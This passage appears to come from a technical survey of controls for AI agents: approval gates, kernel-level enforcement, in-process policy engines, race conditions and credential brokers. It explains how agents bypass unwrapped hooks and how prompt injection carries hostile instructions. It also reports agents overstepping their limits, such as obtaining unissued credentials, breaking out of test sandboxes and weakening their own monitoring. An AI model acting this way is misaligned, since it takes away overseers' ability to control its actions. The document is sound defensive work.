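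A refusal can also leave a refund unpaid. Suppose the gate releases the refund and the tool crashes before contacting the payment provider. When the step restarts, the gate refuses it as a "duplicate", and the customer gets nothing. If the connection breaks during the payment, the shop may not know whether the money moved. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, advises developers to retry such a request with the same idempotency key, a label that marks repeated requests as one operation. A shop using SoundGate would need to retry inside the released tool call, because the gate would refuse a second request as a duplicate.

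### Naming an effect

The gate identifies an effect by run and key together because keys alone would let runs interfere with each other. If one run's `send_confirmation` were rejected, every other run using that key would lose its email too. A second held effect with the same key could also silently replace the first in the list of effects awaiting a decision. Khan keeps both cases as regression tests.

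The drawback is that SoundGate can't detect duplicates across runs. If the customer writes twice and two runs each propose a refund for order 8841, the gate treats the refunds as different effects, and the supervisor has to notice the duplicate.

Within a run, the developer can choose keys in several ways. Khan's tests used names written into the code, such as `refund:{order_id}`, which stay the same when a step restarts. A hash of the tool's arguments also works if the restarted step produces the same arguments. But a step that asks the model to write the email again may get different wording, and so a different key. The framework's call identifiers are convenient, but some frameworks may issue new ones on every restart.

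If each attempt uses a new key, the gate can't detect duplicates, so the courier comes twice. The other three properties still hold. A key that is too broad makes the gate block legitimate actions. If the shop owes the customer two partial refunds on the same order, `refund:8841` covers both, and the gate blocks the second, which is annoying but visible.

A broad key can also hide a changed amount. Unless the developer includes the amount in the key, it isn't part of the request's identity, so approval of `refund:8841` doesn't record whether the supervisor saw $120 or $1,200. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the parameters differ. But Stripe's keys can expire after 24 hours, after which the same key starts a new request. A refund that replays after a long weekend could therefore go out twice if the shop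 relied on Stripe alone. SoundGate still rejects the replay, because it keeps a record that the run has closed even after discarding the details of the run's effects.

### Getting every effect to the gate

Khan's guarantee for SoundGate is conditional. If every operation with an outside effect acts only after a release for its run and key, then every run satisfies the four properties. This condition is complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that the check always run. Nothing inside the gate can establish it, and Khan describes a graded series of measures for establishing it.

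The most basic gate is a wrapper around each tool. It takes 22 lines of Python, or 42 of JavaScript, and needs no change to the framework's source code. Most of the work is finding every tool that needs one. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which proposes security contracts between agent components, lists likely omissions: second names for a tool, direct calls to a provider's library, browser automation, shell commands and recovery procedures. In one of its tests, an effect on an unchecked path happened immediately, even though all the cryptographic checks on the normal path still worked. Scripts that an agent writes for itself are another risk, because they and the processes they start may never appear in an application's own trace, according to *Agent-Warden* (2026), a study of tracking agents from the operating system.

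A model can also create a gap by calling tools that don't exist. Khan had to exclude 117 of 1,000 test runs of Llama 3.3 70B for this reason. If a framework passes unknown tool names to a general-purpose handler, that handler needs a wrapper too.

A static checker, which reads the code without running it, can find some of the places where a developer forgot to add a wrapper. Khan's checker looks for direct calls to a list of known tools. It misses calls that the program selects at run time and calls inside third-party libraries.

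Higher on the ladder, the operating system enforces the route through the gate. A Linux network namespace gives a process its own view of the network. Khan ran each of the five Python frameworks in a namespace where tools could reach only the gate, and unwrapped tools that tried to connect elsewhere got a "network is unreachable" error.

Kernel filters do much the same job without a separate network, using eBPF, a Linux technology for running small verified programs inside the kernel. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a check in the kernel is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with than one in the agent's own process. Khan attached four filters to the tool's group of processes, covering connections and individual messages over IPv4 and IPv6. Each filter allowed traffic only to the gate's address. *Grimlock* (2026)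 independently uses eBPF to force agents' traffic through a guard, on the grounds that agents can easily get around checks in a library.

Neither network measure stops a tool from writing a file that another program then acts on. To prevent this, Khan used seccomp, which restricts a process's system calls, and Landlock, which restricts the files it can touch. Without these restrictions, an unwrapped test tool wrote a file, opened a local socket and created shared memory. Seccomp blocked all three actions. Since most tools need to write something, Khan also showed that Landlock can allow writes in one working folder and block them elsewhere.

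| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open | What happens if a developer forgets a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Tools that someone has wrapped | Every other path | The effect happens unnoticed |
| Static checker | Direct calls to listed tools | Calls chosen at run time, third-party code | The effect happens unless the checker caught it |
| Network namespace | All network traffic from the process | Files, local sockets, shared memory | The connection fails |
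| eBPF filters | Connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Files, local sockets, shared memory | The connection fails |
| seccomp and Landlock | Files, local sockets, shared memory, as configured | Kernel flaws, permitted folders | The blocked operation fails |

The last column shows the main reason to climb the ladder. If wrappers are the only protection and a developer forgets to wrap the `goodwill_credit` tool, the tool fails open, so payments go out unchecked and the shop may not find out for months. If the kernel blocks the tool's connection, the same mistake fails closed, so the new feature breaks the first time someone uses it and the developer looks for the cause.

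The network measures also block the legitimate refund. A tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the payment provider, even after the gate releases the refund, and SoundGate issues verdicts but doesn't forward payments. The shop would need another process, outside the restrictions, that holds the payment key and pays only on a release. Khan's tests didn't need one because their effects were harmless local actions. The tests also used scripted plans, so they didn't need the connection to a model provider that a live agent would need. *Kairos* (2026) instead encloses the whole agent in a virtual machine, where its scripts and tool calls pass through the same monitor.

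Kernel restrictions can't replace the gate either. *ContractWarden* (2026) observes that seccomp and Landlock limit access to resources but don't by themselves express rules that depend on what has happened during a task. They can keep a tool away from the payment provider, but they can't hold one refund for ten minutes while a supervisor reads the case. The shop needs the restrictions to force effects through the gate, and the gate to decide on each one.

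Complete mediation is also easy to overclaim. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a kernel-level gateway for agent tools, withdrew an earlier claim that the gateway checked all 123 paths. A new count found 59 paths, of which the gateway checked 43. Of the other 16, ten were harmless, but six reached the system without a check. Such a count covers only the paths someone thought to list. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) adds maintenance interfaces, exported credentials and administrators' bypasses to the places a reviewer has to examine.

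### Checking the gate itself

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and SoundGate's decision logic comes close. Khan used four tools on it:

- Verus, a proof tool for Rust, proved the four properties for a model that handles one request at a time.
- TLC, a checker for models written in the specification language TLA+, tried every possible order of requests for small numbers of runs and keys. The largest search covered about 75 million states and found no violation.
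- TLAPS, a proof system for the same language, proved that the gate's invariants hold for any number of runs and keys.
- Loom ran the actual Rust code through every way in which two competing threads could take turns, in three small scenarios.

Verus, TLC and TLAPS check a model of the gate, and the program could differ from that model. Khan therefore sent the same random requests to both and compared the replies and stored records after each one. The program and the model agreed on all 12 million operations. For two runs with two keys each, Khan checked every operation from every reachable state and again found no difference. This is strong testing, but it doesn't prove that the code matches the model, and Khan doesn't claim that it does.

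A test suite that always passes may just be weak, so Khan planted five errors in the gate. The exhaustive comparison found four, and Loom found the fifth, which mattered only when a decision and a cancellation arrived at the same moment.

The work also uncovered two defects. Random testing found that, in an early version, an agent could submit a refund that needed approval and, while the gate held it, submit it again with the approval flag off. The gate released the refund but left the original request waiting, so a later approval would have released it a second time. Model checking found that if a supervisor rejected a refund that had already gone out, the gate recorded it as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both defects.

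Khan argues that the gate's four rules are easy to state but hard to implement when requests compete and machines crash. This is a reply to the possible objection that the exercise proves only that a gate which enforces four rules enforces four rules. As evidence, Khan cites one bug involving keys reused across runs and another involving the clean-up of closed runs. The reply is convincing about the gate's logic. The approval-flag defect, which Khan doesn't cite here, also supports it, because it allowed refunds without approval in a program whose only purpose was to prevent them. But the proofs don't cover the condition that every effect passes through the gate, and in a shop with fifty tools, the next unapproved refund will probably come from an effect that bypasses it.

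The trusted computing base also includes the Rust compiler and standard library, the network software, the operating system and the disk. Khan argues that most faults in these components would lose or delay a request and so would not cause a release. As a partial check, Khan sent the running gate 180,000 malformed messages, and none produced a release.

### What the gate costs

On τ-bench's retail tasks, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, and at most 3.3 milliseconds, in conversations lasting over half a minute. Khan ran 20 conversations with the gate and 20 without. The gate approved all 20 writes immediately, so these figures leave out the time a human would take to approve them. Eight of the 20 tasks scored differently with the gate, three of them better, which suggests the differences came from variation in GPT-4o and the simulated customer. Twenty conversations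 are too few to rule out a small effect on task success.

A gate that keeps its records only in memory loses its record of released refunds when it restarts, so the shop would want the version that writes each decision to disk before replying. In Khan's load tests, that version took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the time a supervisor may take to respond. If the gate is down, the wrapper refuses all refunds until someone restarts the gate.

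With SoundGate in place, no effect leaked in the 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows, the 300 on LangGraph.js, the 400 with an injected refund instruction, or the earlier live LangGraph runs. The design should prevent all leaks if every effect goes through the wrapper, so these results are mainly evidence that the wrapper works with real frameworks. They don't measure how often a production team would forget to wrap an effect.

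### What the gate leaves undone

SoundGate holds an effect that needs approval without pausing the whole agent. While a refund waits for a supervisor, the agent's other branches keep reading records and making plans, and the information behind those plans may be out of date by the time the supervisor answers. Any resulting action that needs approval still has to wait for its own decision.

The gate can't recall a payment it has released. Some payments have two stages, an authorisation that reserves the money and a later capture that collects it. The developer can give each stage its own key and approval, but if the supervisor approves the authorisation and rejects the capture, the money stays reserved until something else cancels the reservation. The gate also can't stop a blocking tool that is still running after a cancellation, but it will refuse any new effect the tool submits.

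SoundGate also accepts approvals from a supervisor who approves everything, or from an attacker who has stolen the supervisor's secret key. It never forces a decision, so a forgotten refund can wait indefinitely. Khan addresses this with a separate timer that sends an ordinary rejection when a deadline passes. In the test, the rejection also blocked a valid approval that arrived late, so a customer whose supervisor is slow would need a new request.

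## Controls placed within or beyond the agent's reach

SoundGate runs as its own process, and Khan needed operating system restrictions to stop tools from bypassing it. Many controls instead run as a library inside the agent's own program, which is easier. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a good example, partly because Microsoft publishes a frank list of what the toolkit doesn't do.

### A policy engine in the agent's own process

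Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit's policy engine as "the kernel for AI agents". The engine attaches to hooks that frameworks already offer, such as LangChain's callbacks and the middleware of Microsoft Agent Framework, so developers can add it without rewriting their agents.

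Suppose the online shop's developer writes a rule that `issue_refund` needs approval. When the model proposes a refund, the framework calls the toolkit's hook with the tool's name and arguments. The engine checks them against its rules, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond in at least 99% of cases, and the framework then runs the tool or reports a refusal. Rules can be fairly elaborate. In one example from *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), deleting a user's record requires two approvals, with a 30-minute time limit. But the arrangement is still the same as the refund callback, with a much better rule engine.

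The toolkit also sorts agents into four "execution rings", named after the privilege levels that processors enforce in hardware. An agent's ring depends on a trust score between 0 and 1000. New agents start at the bottom and move up as their score rises. In mosiddi's table, an agent with a score of 900 or more has full system access and can modify policies. Operators can change these settings, but as they stand, an agent that behaves well can gain the right to edit its own rules, even though its past behavior doesn't constrain what the model writes next. This falls far short of Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

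Configuration is another weak point. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the engine allows every action if the developer forgets to load policies, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". But if the engine hits an error while evaluating a rule, it refuses the action. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that rules that match on names don't apply to a tool registered under an unexpected name. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses anything no rule permits. In strict mode, the forgotten `goodwill_credit` tool would fail the first time someone used it.

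### The case against sharing a process

An operating system normally stops one process from writing to another's memory, but code has no such protection from other code in the same process. A Python program can replace its own functions while it runs, so code running in the agent's process could replace the policy check with one that approves every action. It could also bypass the check by contacting the payment provider through a path that has no hook.

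Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, raise both objections to Microsoft's toolkit and similar products. They argue that a deterministic rule engine doesn't help if the agent's side decides whether to call it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, add that a hook can inspect the parameters of a tool call but can't control what the tool then does, for instance when it starts another program. Each team proposes a rival system, so it has a reason to stress the contrast.

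Dobrin and Chmiel's claim that any control in the agent's address space is reachable by the agent "by construction" is too strong for many agents. The shop's support agent, for example, can only look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. None of these tools runs code in the framework's process, so the agent can't rewrite the policy check unless a tool has a serious bug. The claim is much stronger for an agent with a shell or a code interpreter. Its code may run under the same user account as the framework, and could then edit the framework's files or shut it down.

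Engineers at Microsoft reached the critics' conclusion from experience. The first version of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, kept the framework, the model's code and the credentials on one machine. During an early test, with no attacker involved, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the framework's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it, which gave the agent a credential that the framework had never issued.

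Microsoft concluded that better checks in the same process would not have closed the gap, because a hook can inspect a command but "the agent can inspect the hook right back". The team moved the model's code and tools into a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and blocked outgoing traffic by default. The team had no rival governance toolkit to promote, which makes its agreement with the critics somewhat more credible.

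Microsoft doesn't really dispute the criticism in its documentation either. It calls the toolkit "application-layer middleware" and recommends adding containers, network policies and access management underneath. A container is an isolated environment for running a program. mosiddi describes putting the policy engine in a sidecar, a second container beside the agent's. Dobrin and Chmiel's comparison therefore uses a setup with fewer protections than Microsoft recommends for production. Microsoft is less careful in its marketing, however. In a post from May, Microsoft (2026) presents governance "in the same process" as a convenience for developers.

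The sidecar solves only the tampering problem. The agent's code can no longer overwrite the engine, but it may still bypass the engine and contact the payment provider directly. In mosiddi's example, both containers run in one pod, the unit that the container manager Kubernetes uses to group containers. Containers in a pod share a network address, so an ordinary network policy applies the same rules to both. To keep the agent from making payments directly, the shop would have to move the process that makes payments to another pod or withhold the payment key from the agent.

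### A separate process on the only path

Dobrin and Chmiel set four requirements for a control that an agent can't avoid:

- Process separation: the control runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, configuration or stored data.
- A single path: every consequential action passes through the control before it takes effect, because the deployment offers no other route.
- Failing closed: the system refuses an action if the control is unreachable or its reply is invalid, and the agent doesn't start at all without the control.
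- Signed evidence: every allowed action goes into a log that outsiders can verify, with a signature from a key that the control doesn't hold.

Process separation and the single path are versions of Anderson's requirements that the monitor be tamper-proof and always run. The start-up rule is a useful addition because it prevents an agent from running for months without its control before anyone notices. The log is a means of detection, so it could reveal that a compromised control had approved refunds against the shop's policy, but only after the money had gone.

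The paper's own control, the Unfireable Safety Kernel, is a Rust program behind four checkpoints. These are in the web server, the application's middleware, the point where the application calls each tool, and the client library that contacts the kernel. A checklist fails the build if a checkpoint is missing, and a background process looks for allowed actions that skipped a checkpoint. These are good engineering measures, but it remains an assumption about the deployment that every action goes through the kernel, just as complete mediation was for SoundGate. The paper also assumes the operator's machines and network are trustworthy.

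Dobrin and Chmiel advertise a machine-checked proof that the system fails closed. They used Kani, a tool that checks a Rust function for all possible inputs, on the function that decides whether to send a request to the kernel after earlier requests have failed. The function takes a three-valued state and two yes-or-no inputs, which makes twelve cases, and an ordinary test in the same codebase runs all twelve. The proof covers code that ships, not just a model of it, but it addresses a small part of the problem. It shows that the client library refuses to proceed while it has marked the kernel as unreachable, but does not show that every action goes through the client library. A separate proof, with the solver Z3, covers a model of the gate. Dobrin and Chmiel have tested the signing of approvals and the evaluation of policies but have not proved them correct.

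They also ran the kernel against a self-modifying research system, driven by a program they had built to escape. The program attempted 1,000 changes to the system's own code. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296. With the off switch engaged, it blocked 300 more changes, 91 of which were harmless. The result supports the implementation, but only for the attacks the developers thought of. They assumed the program couldn't read the operator's signing key, didn't confirm that allowed changes took effect, and had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment.

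AgentKernel would put an external monitor around more of the agent's activity. Zou and colleagues describe a chain of agents that reviews and deploys code. An attacker hides an instruction in a comment, one agent saves a summary of it, and another later trusts the summary and deploys malicious code. The deployment may look like any other, so AgentKernel would label the comment as untrusted when it arrives, carry the label into the agents' memory, and check the label before the deployment. It would also verify which agent delegated the task and on whose authority.

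A governing process of this kind can apply rules about refunds, approvals and where a claim came from. In the shop, it could record that "the supervisor has already approved" came from a customer's message. But it can enforce those rules only on actions that pass through it, and a program started by a tool may call the operating system directly. Zou and colleagues therefore add checks on system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start a program or use the network.

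### Rules loaded before the agent starts

ActPlane, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built for coding agents, puts the rules themselves in the operating system's kernel. If the shop kept its approvals as files, a rule in ActPlane's language could protect them from the agent:

`block write "/srv/approvals/**" if AGENT`

Before the agent starts, a compiler turns such rules into a compact table. A privileged process then loads the table into the kernel, together with an enforcement engine that uses eBPF, the technology behind Khan's network filters. The agent starts in a process labeled `AGENT`, and any program that process starts inherits the label and the rules. The agent may add restrictions for itself or its helpers, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken a rule loaded earlier. An attacker who takes over the agent completely can remove only the restrictions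 the agent placed on itself.

If an agent writes a script that deletes a protected file, a check on tool calls may receive only a harmless-looking request to run the script. The kernel receives the request to delete the file, and can trace it to the agent because the running script inherits the agent's label.

Labels also let ActPlane enforce rules about a sequence of events, much like Schneider's security automaton. A process that reads a password file acquires a label, and a rule can forbid any process with that label from opening a network connection. Another rule can prevent the agent from saving a new version of the code unless the tests have passed since the last change.

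The word `block` in the rule makes the kernel refuse the operation before performing it. ActPlane also offers `kill`, which ends the process after the operation has happened. This can stop a long attack halfway, but it is too late to prevent an effect that takes only one system call. Joos and Pradel (2026) show this danger in *AgentBouncer* with another monitor that reacts after the event, AgentSentinel. When a malicious tool deleted a system file, AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion as unsafe and killed the process, but the file was already gone.

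ActPlane's enforcement engine has about 1,800 lines of code, which Anderson might have considered small enough to analyse. But it runs inside the Linux kernel, and Zheng and colleagues treat attacks on the kernel as out of scope. They also leave the compiler out of the trusted computing base because they say its bugs can weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems generous, since the same compiler translates the operator's rules before the agent starts, and a bug could make a loaded rule weaker than the one the operator wrote.

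Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded coding sessions, based on 38 rules from real projects. In some sessions the agent broke a rule directly, in some it did so through a script, and in others a harmless-looking file hid the forbidden step. Two tool-call checkers and a language model used as a filter caught almost none of the hidden violations. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of sessions, compared with 45% to 49% for those three. The agent ended up complying in 86 of the 114 sessions with a violation.

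Most of the remaining failures came from the rules, which a language model had translated from each project's English instructions into ActPlane's language. Some translations were too narrow. After the model revised the rules for the 28 failed sessions, 26 of those sessions gave the correct result. The kernel's guarantee applies to the loaded rule, which may differ from the instruction the project's maintainers wrote.

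### What a system call reveals

Rules in the operating system have a more basic limit. The kernel can allow or forbid a connection, but it can't distinguish a harmful use of that connection from a legitimate one. A refund appears to it as an encrypted connection to the payment provider's address, so an approved refund of $120, an unapproved refund of $12,000 and a harmless status check look much the same. Joos and Pradel give a similar example from software development, where installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443.

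Zheng and colleagues measured how many written rules an operating system could enforce. They found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. ActPlane could in principle enforce 45% of them, of which about two thirds depended on a single event and the rest on a sequence of events. Another 38% required inspecting the contents of files, and 17% concerned the agent's reasoning or style. Coding is a favourable case because much of the work is opening files and running commands. The operating system could probably enforce a smaller share of the rules for a support desk, where most consequential actions are requests to outside services.

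A second experiment supports the same conclusion. An unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 simulated workplace and personal-assistant tasks, and ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 cases it did not stop involved harmful messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside a service, such as an upload or a database edit. A refund would also be a change inside a service.

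Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against running `git` doesn't cover a custom program that does the same job, although the kernel still receives that program's file and network requests. Zou and colleagues point out that a false memory saved through a permitted file write breaks no system-call rule.

SoundGate avoids this limit because each request specifies the effect and includes a flag for approval. But the developer has to supply that information and cannot do so in advance for every script a coding agent might write.

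### A language model for the unclear cases

AgentBouncer tries to recover the missing meaning with a second language model. Joos and Pradel use seccomp to make the kernel pause a system call and pass it to a supervising process before carrying it out. The supervisor first checks the call against a list of 60 permitted patterns, such as running standard system programs, and against its earlier decisions in the run. If neither determines whether to allow the call, the supervisor sends it to the language model with the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model judges whether the call is necessary and whether it is safe. Outgoing web traffic must pass through a proxy that decrypts it, so the model can read the request itself, which for a refund might include the amount.

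The context allows finer decisions. Adding a line to a user's shell settings is reasonable if the task is to configure the shell, but suspicious if the task is to update a README. When the malicious tool tried to delete a system file, AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the rest of the tool's work proceed, and the agent finished its task.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four delivery methods to make 340 attacks on coding agents. AgentBouncer reduced the share that succeeded from 99.41% without supervision to 10.59% (36 attacks), and the agent still solved about as many ordinary tasks. This would be a large improvement for a team that now runs coding agents without supervision.

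The structure can guarantee that a supervised system call waits for an answer, whatever the agent's model writes, as long as the kernel and the supervisor work correctly. But guaranteeing that no harmful call gets through would also require the second model to always judge correctly, and it failed to do so in 36 successful attacks. An attacker may also influence what the second model reads. In the prompt-injection tests, the malicious instruction was part of the task description, which AgentBouncer passes on as the user's task. The agent's stated reason may also come from a model that the attacker has already misled.

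A wrong answer can also affect more than one file, because the second model may save time by extending its permission to a whole folder for the rest of the run. Operators can add fixed prohibitions, which the supervisor applies without consulting the model. These would be structural controls on any action that a system call or a decrypted web request clearly identifies, but the default list contains no prohibitions.

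### When the assumed boundary was missing

All these designs assume something about the agent's surroundings, and in 2026 several AI laboratories found that such assumptions were false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet.

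*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares these incidents with others at Google and OpenAI. A test of Google's Gemini also had unintended internet access, and the model entered the systems of three real organisations. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, though only after it had got in. The public record of that case is limited to press reports and statements to journalists. At OpenAI, isolation was in place, but agents defeated it and compromised another company's production systems.

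In the Anthropic and Google cases, a guarantee that depended on having no route to the internet would have failed before the model wrote anything. OpenAI's case is harder because the agents' own actions made the assumption false. A boundary therefore needs checking both before an agent starts and while it runs, which is Raftari's main recommendation. The models were inconsistent in restraining themselves, as one of Anthropic's research models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while others carried on.

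Reviewing the records afterwards is no substitute, because a review can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test sessions and identified three incidents. A fourth was found only when someone examined sessions that the review had left out. Agents may also interfere with monitoring. OpenAI described two cases, reported by ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

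OpenAI set out new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Removing internet access is a structural control if no route out remains, because then nothing a model writes can reach an outside system. The same assumption that no route remains failed in Anthropic's tests, and the continual testing is a way to check it. Anderson's objection to attack exercises applies to these tests too, but one successful attempt to get out reveals a route that OpenAI can then close, so the tests are valuable even though they guarantee nothing.

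If models can't interfere with it, the halt system gives OpenAI a different kind of assurance, that a job will stop producing output within 35 seconds of the order. It doesn't rule out any particular action during those 35 seconds, and stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a tool that is already running. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, which may depend on the kind of monitoring that the agents in the October cases had weakened.

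## Authorisation that must still hold when the action happens

Suppose a company gives two purchasing agents a shared budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. A gate checks every purchase against the total already spent, and neither agent has any other way to pay. The company can still overspend:

| Step | Event | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate checks the $45,000 purchase against a total of $0 and allows it | $0 |
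| 2 | The gate checks the $60,000 purchase against a total of $0 and allows it | $0 |
| 3 | The first agent pays | $45,000 |
| 4 | The second agent pays | $105,000 |

Both checks were correct at the time. But the first payment changed the total after the gate had checked the second purchase, and that purchase was not checked again.

The two checks and two payments can happen in six orders, and only two keep the company within its budget. In one, the first agent pays before the gate checks the $60,000 purchase, which the gate then refuses because it would bring the total to $105,000. In the other, the $60,000 payment goes through first and the gate refuses the $45,000 purchase. In the remaining four orders, both checks come before either payment, so the gate approves both purchases.

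The figures come from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), which calls this failure write skew, a database term. Each agent relies on the same total but records only its own payment. Neither overwrites the other's record, so a database that checks only for conflicting writes does not detect the failure.

Sterling's remedy is to give a single component, the "meta-agent", a view of the whole state and the sole power to change it. Agents can only propose changes, and the meta-agent accepts or rejects each one using a fixed list of rules, not a language model's judgement. Sterling proves that the rules then hold whatever the agents propose. The proof does not cover the surrounding program, which has to record outside events faithfully, so the budget is protected only if the recorded total matches the money that has left the bank.

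### A state between decision and action

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives a general account of the problem. Let *s* be the state of the system, such as the total spent, and *a* an action, such as paying $60,000. Fernandez uses two functions:

- The decision function D(*s*, *a*) returns allow, refuse or escalate, where escalate means that the action waits for a supervisor.
- The transition function T(*s*, *a*) gives the state that results from the action.

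An action is admissible in a state if the rules permit it there. For the budget, a payment of *x* is admissible when *s* + *x* ≤ 100,000, and T(*s*, *x*) = *s* + *x*.

A split system runs D and T as separate steps:

*s* → decide → *s*<sub>D</sub> → outside change → *s*\* → act → T(*s*\*, *a*)

Here *s*<sub>D</sub> is the old state together with the recorded decision. Something outside the system's control may then change the state to *s*\* before the action happens, so that the system acts in *s*\* on a decision it made in *s*. An atomic system computes the decision and the new state in one indivisible step, so there is no intermediate state to change.

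Fernandez's theorem is that a split system cannot guarantee that every action is admissible when it happens, while an atomic system can. The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that an outside change can make an action inadmissible. The second is that outside changes can happen in the gap, where the system can't prevent, delay or reorder them and D can't foresee them.

The proof constructs one run that goes wrong. In the budget example, D allows the $60,000 payment when the total is $0. The other agent's $45,000 payment then goes through, but the system still makes the $60,000 payment based on its recorded decision, bringing the total to $105,000. In an atomic system, the $60,000 payment either comes first and is admissible, or comes second and D does not allow it because the total is already $45,000.

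Fernandez's assumption about state is slightly too weak. It requires that D allow some action in some state, and that an outside change can produce a state where some action is inadmissible, but these could be different actions. A system with one action that is always permitted and another that is never permitted would meet the assumption, and separating its decisions from its actions would do no harm. The proof needs a single action that D allows and an outside change then makes inadmissible. The assumption is easy to fix because budgets, quotas and file locks all provide such an action.

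Fernandez points out that checking again just before paying still leaves a gap, because the second check and the payment are separate steps and the total can change between them. Keeping the total in a fast shared store such as Redis has the same weakness. A shorter gap may be good enough if outside changes are rare, but the protection then depends on lucky timing.

### The supervisor's answer needs a fresh check

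Waiting for human approval can stretch the gap between proposing an action and taking it from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the online shop's agent proposes the $120 refund for the broken kettle at ten in the morning, an employee refunds the same order over the phone at noon, and the supervisor approves the agent's proposal at three. The refund was due when the agent proposed it but is no longer due when the supervisor approves it.

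In Fernandez's model, escalating an action records the request and changes nothing else in the state. If the supervisor later approves, the action takes effect in the state at that time, which may differ from the state when the agent asked. The system therefore has to check again that the action is admissible when the supervisor answers, and perform the check and the action as one atomic step. Otherwise the theorem applies to the supervisor's decision just as it did to the gate's, because the state can change between the approval and the action. Passing the case to a more senior supervisor leaves the same gap after that person's approval.

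At this point SoundGate checks only whether the run has been cancelled, so it would release the kettle refund at three o'clock. The customer would receive $240 unless the payment tool or the provider detected the earlier refund.

### An old race and the usual ways to close it

Programmers have long known this kind of failure as a race between time of check and time of use. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may access a file and then opens it, but an attacker swaps the file in between. Fernandez acknowledges this history and claims to add a model of the whole system's state, a treatment of escalation, and a description of the systems that are immune.

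The result on escalation is useful because it is easy to treat a human approval as final. The main theorem adds less, because it comes close to restating the definition of an atomic system. Locks, database transactions and conditional writes can all close the gap, but Fernandez counts each of them as a way to build an atomic system, and anything else that closed the gap would also make the system atomic by definition. The theorem doesn't show that any particular product can't be fixed.

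A buyer can ask whether a policy engine's decision and the action it permits happen as one atomic step. Fernandez classifies role-based access control, Open Policy Agent and Cedar (the policy language of AWS's gateway) as split, because another program carries out the action after they have decided. The container manager Kubernetes falls in between, because it ties its admission check fairly closely to the object it is creating, but not to a quota that several objects share. These classifications describe the usual arrangement, but a developer can still put a policy engine inside an atomic layer. Some rules don't need an atomic layer. For example, if the rule is "no refund above $500" and nobody can alter the amount or the rule after the check, a change elsewhere can't make the refund break the rule.

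For the shared budget, a database can check and change the total in one statement:

`UPDATE budget SET spent = spent + 60000 WHERE spent + 60000 <= 100000;`

The database changes the row only if the condition holds at the moment of the change, and it returns whether the row changed. If it didn't, the gate refuses the purchase. At most one of the two agents' requests can succeed, no matter how they interleave.

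But this statement protects only the company's record, and the payment happens at a bank. So the company has to set the money aside in its record before it pays. If the payment then fails, the budget shows $60,000 set aside but not spent. That is a nuisance for the purchasing department, but it doesn't break the limit.

The same boundary matters for Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol, the only system in the comparison that Fernandez classes as fully atomic. It issues a single-use token and consumes it in the same ledger operation, which ties the decision to the ledger's state. If the token authorises a payment at an outside provider, the payment is still a separate step. For atomicity to cover the payment too, the provider itself would have to check a condition, such as "only if this record is still at version 7", while making the payment.

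### Credentials the agent never holds

An atomic check is no use if the agent can avoid it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) requires every governed action to pass through its controller "by credential topology, not convention". Credential topology means which components hold which keys, as when only the shop's gate held the payment key.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, work it out for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. The agent has no credentials for changing production systems. It proposes a change to a separate admission service, which reviews the proposal and signs a certificate for one operation, on one target, with specified parameters. The agent takes the certificate to the broker, which checks that:

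- the signature is valid and the request matches the certificate;
- the certificate has not expired, and nobody has revoked it or changed the policy since;
- nobody has used the certificate before;
- the target is still in roughly the state that the admission service saw;
- the cloud provider, or a proxy that the broker controls, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

The broker only then obtains a temporary credential for that operation and makes the change. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on AWS, which is the AWS minimum.

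In He and Yu's example, an agent gets permission to open port 443 in a firewall for a group of internal addresses. Before the agent uses the permission, someone takes that part of the network out of service. The broker looks up the current state, finds that it no longer matches the certificate and refuses.

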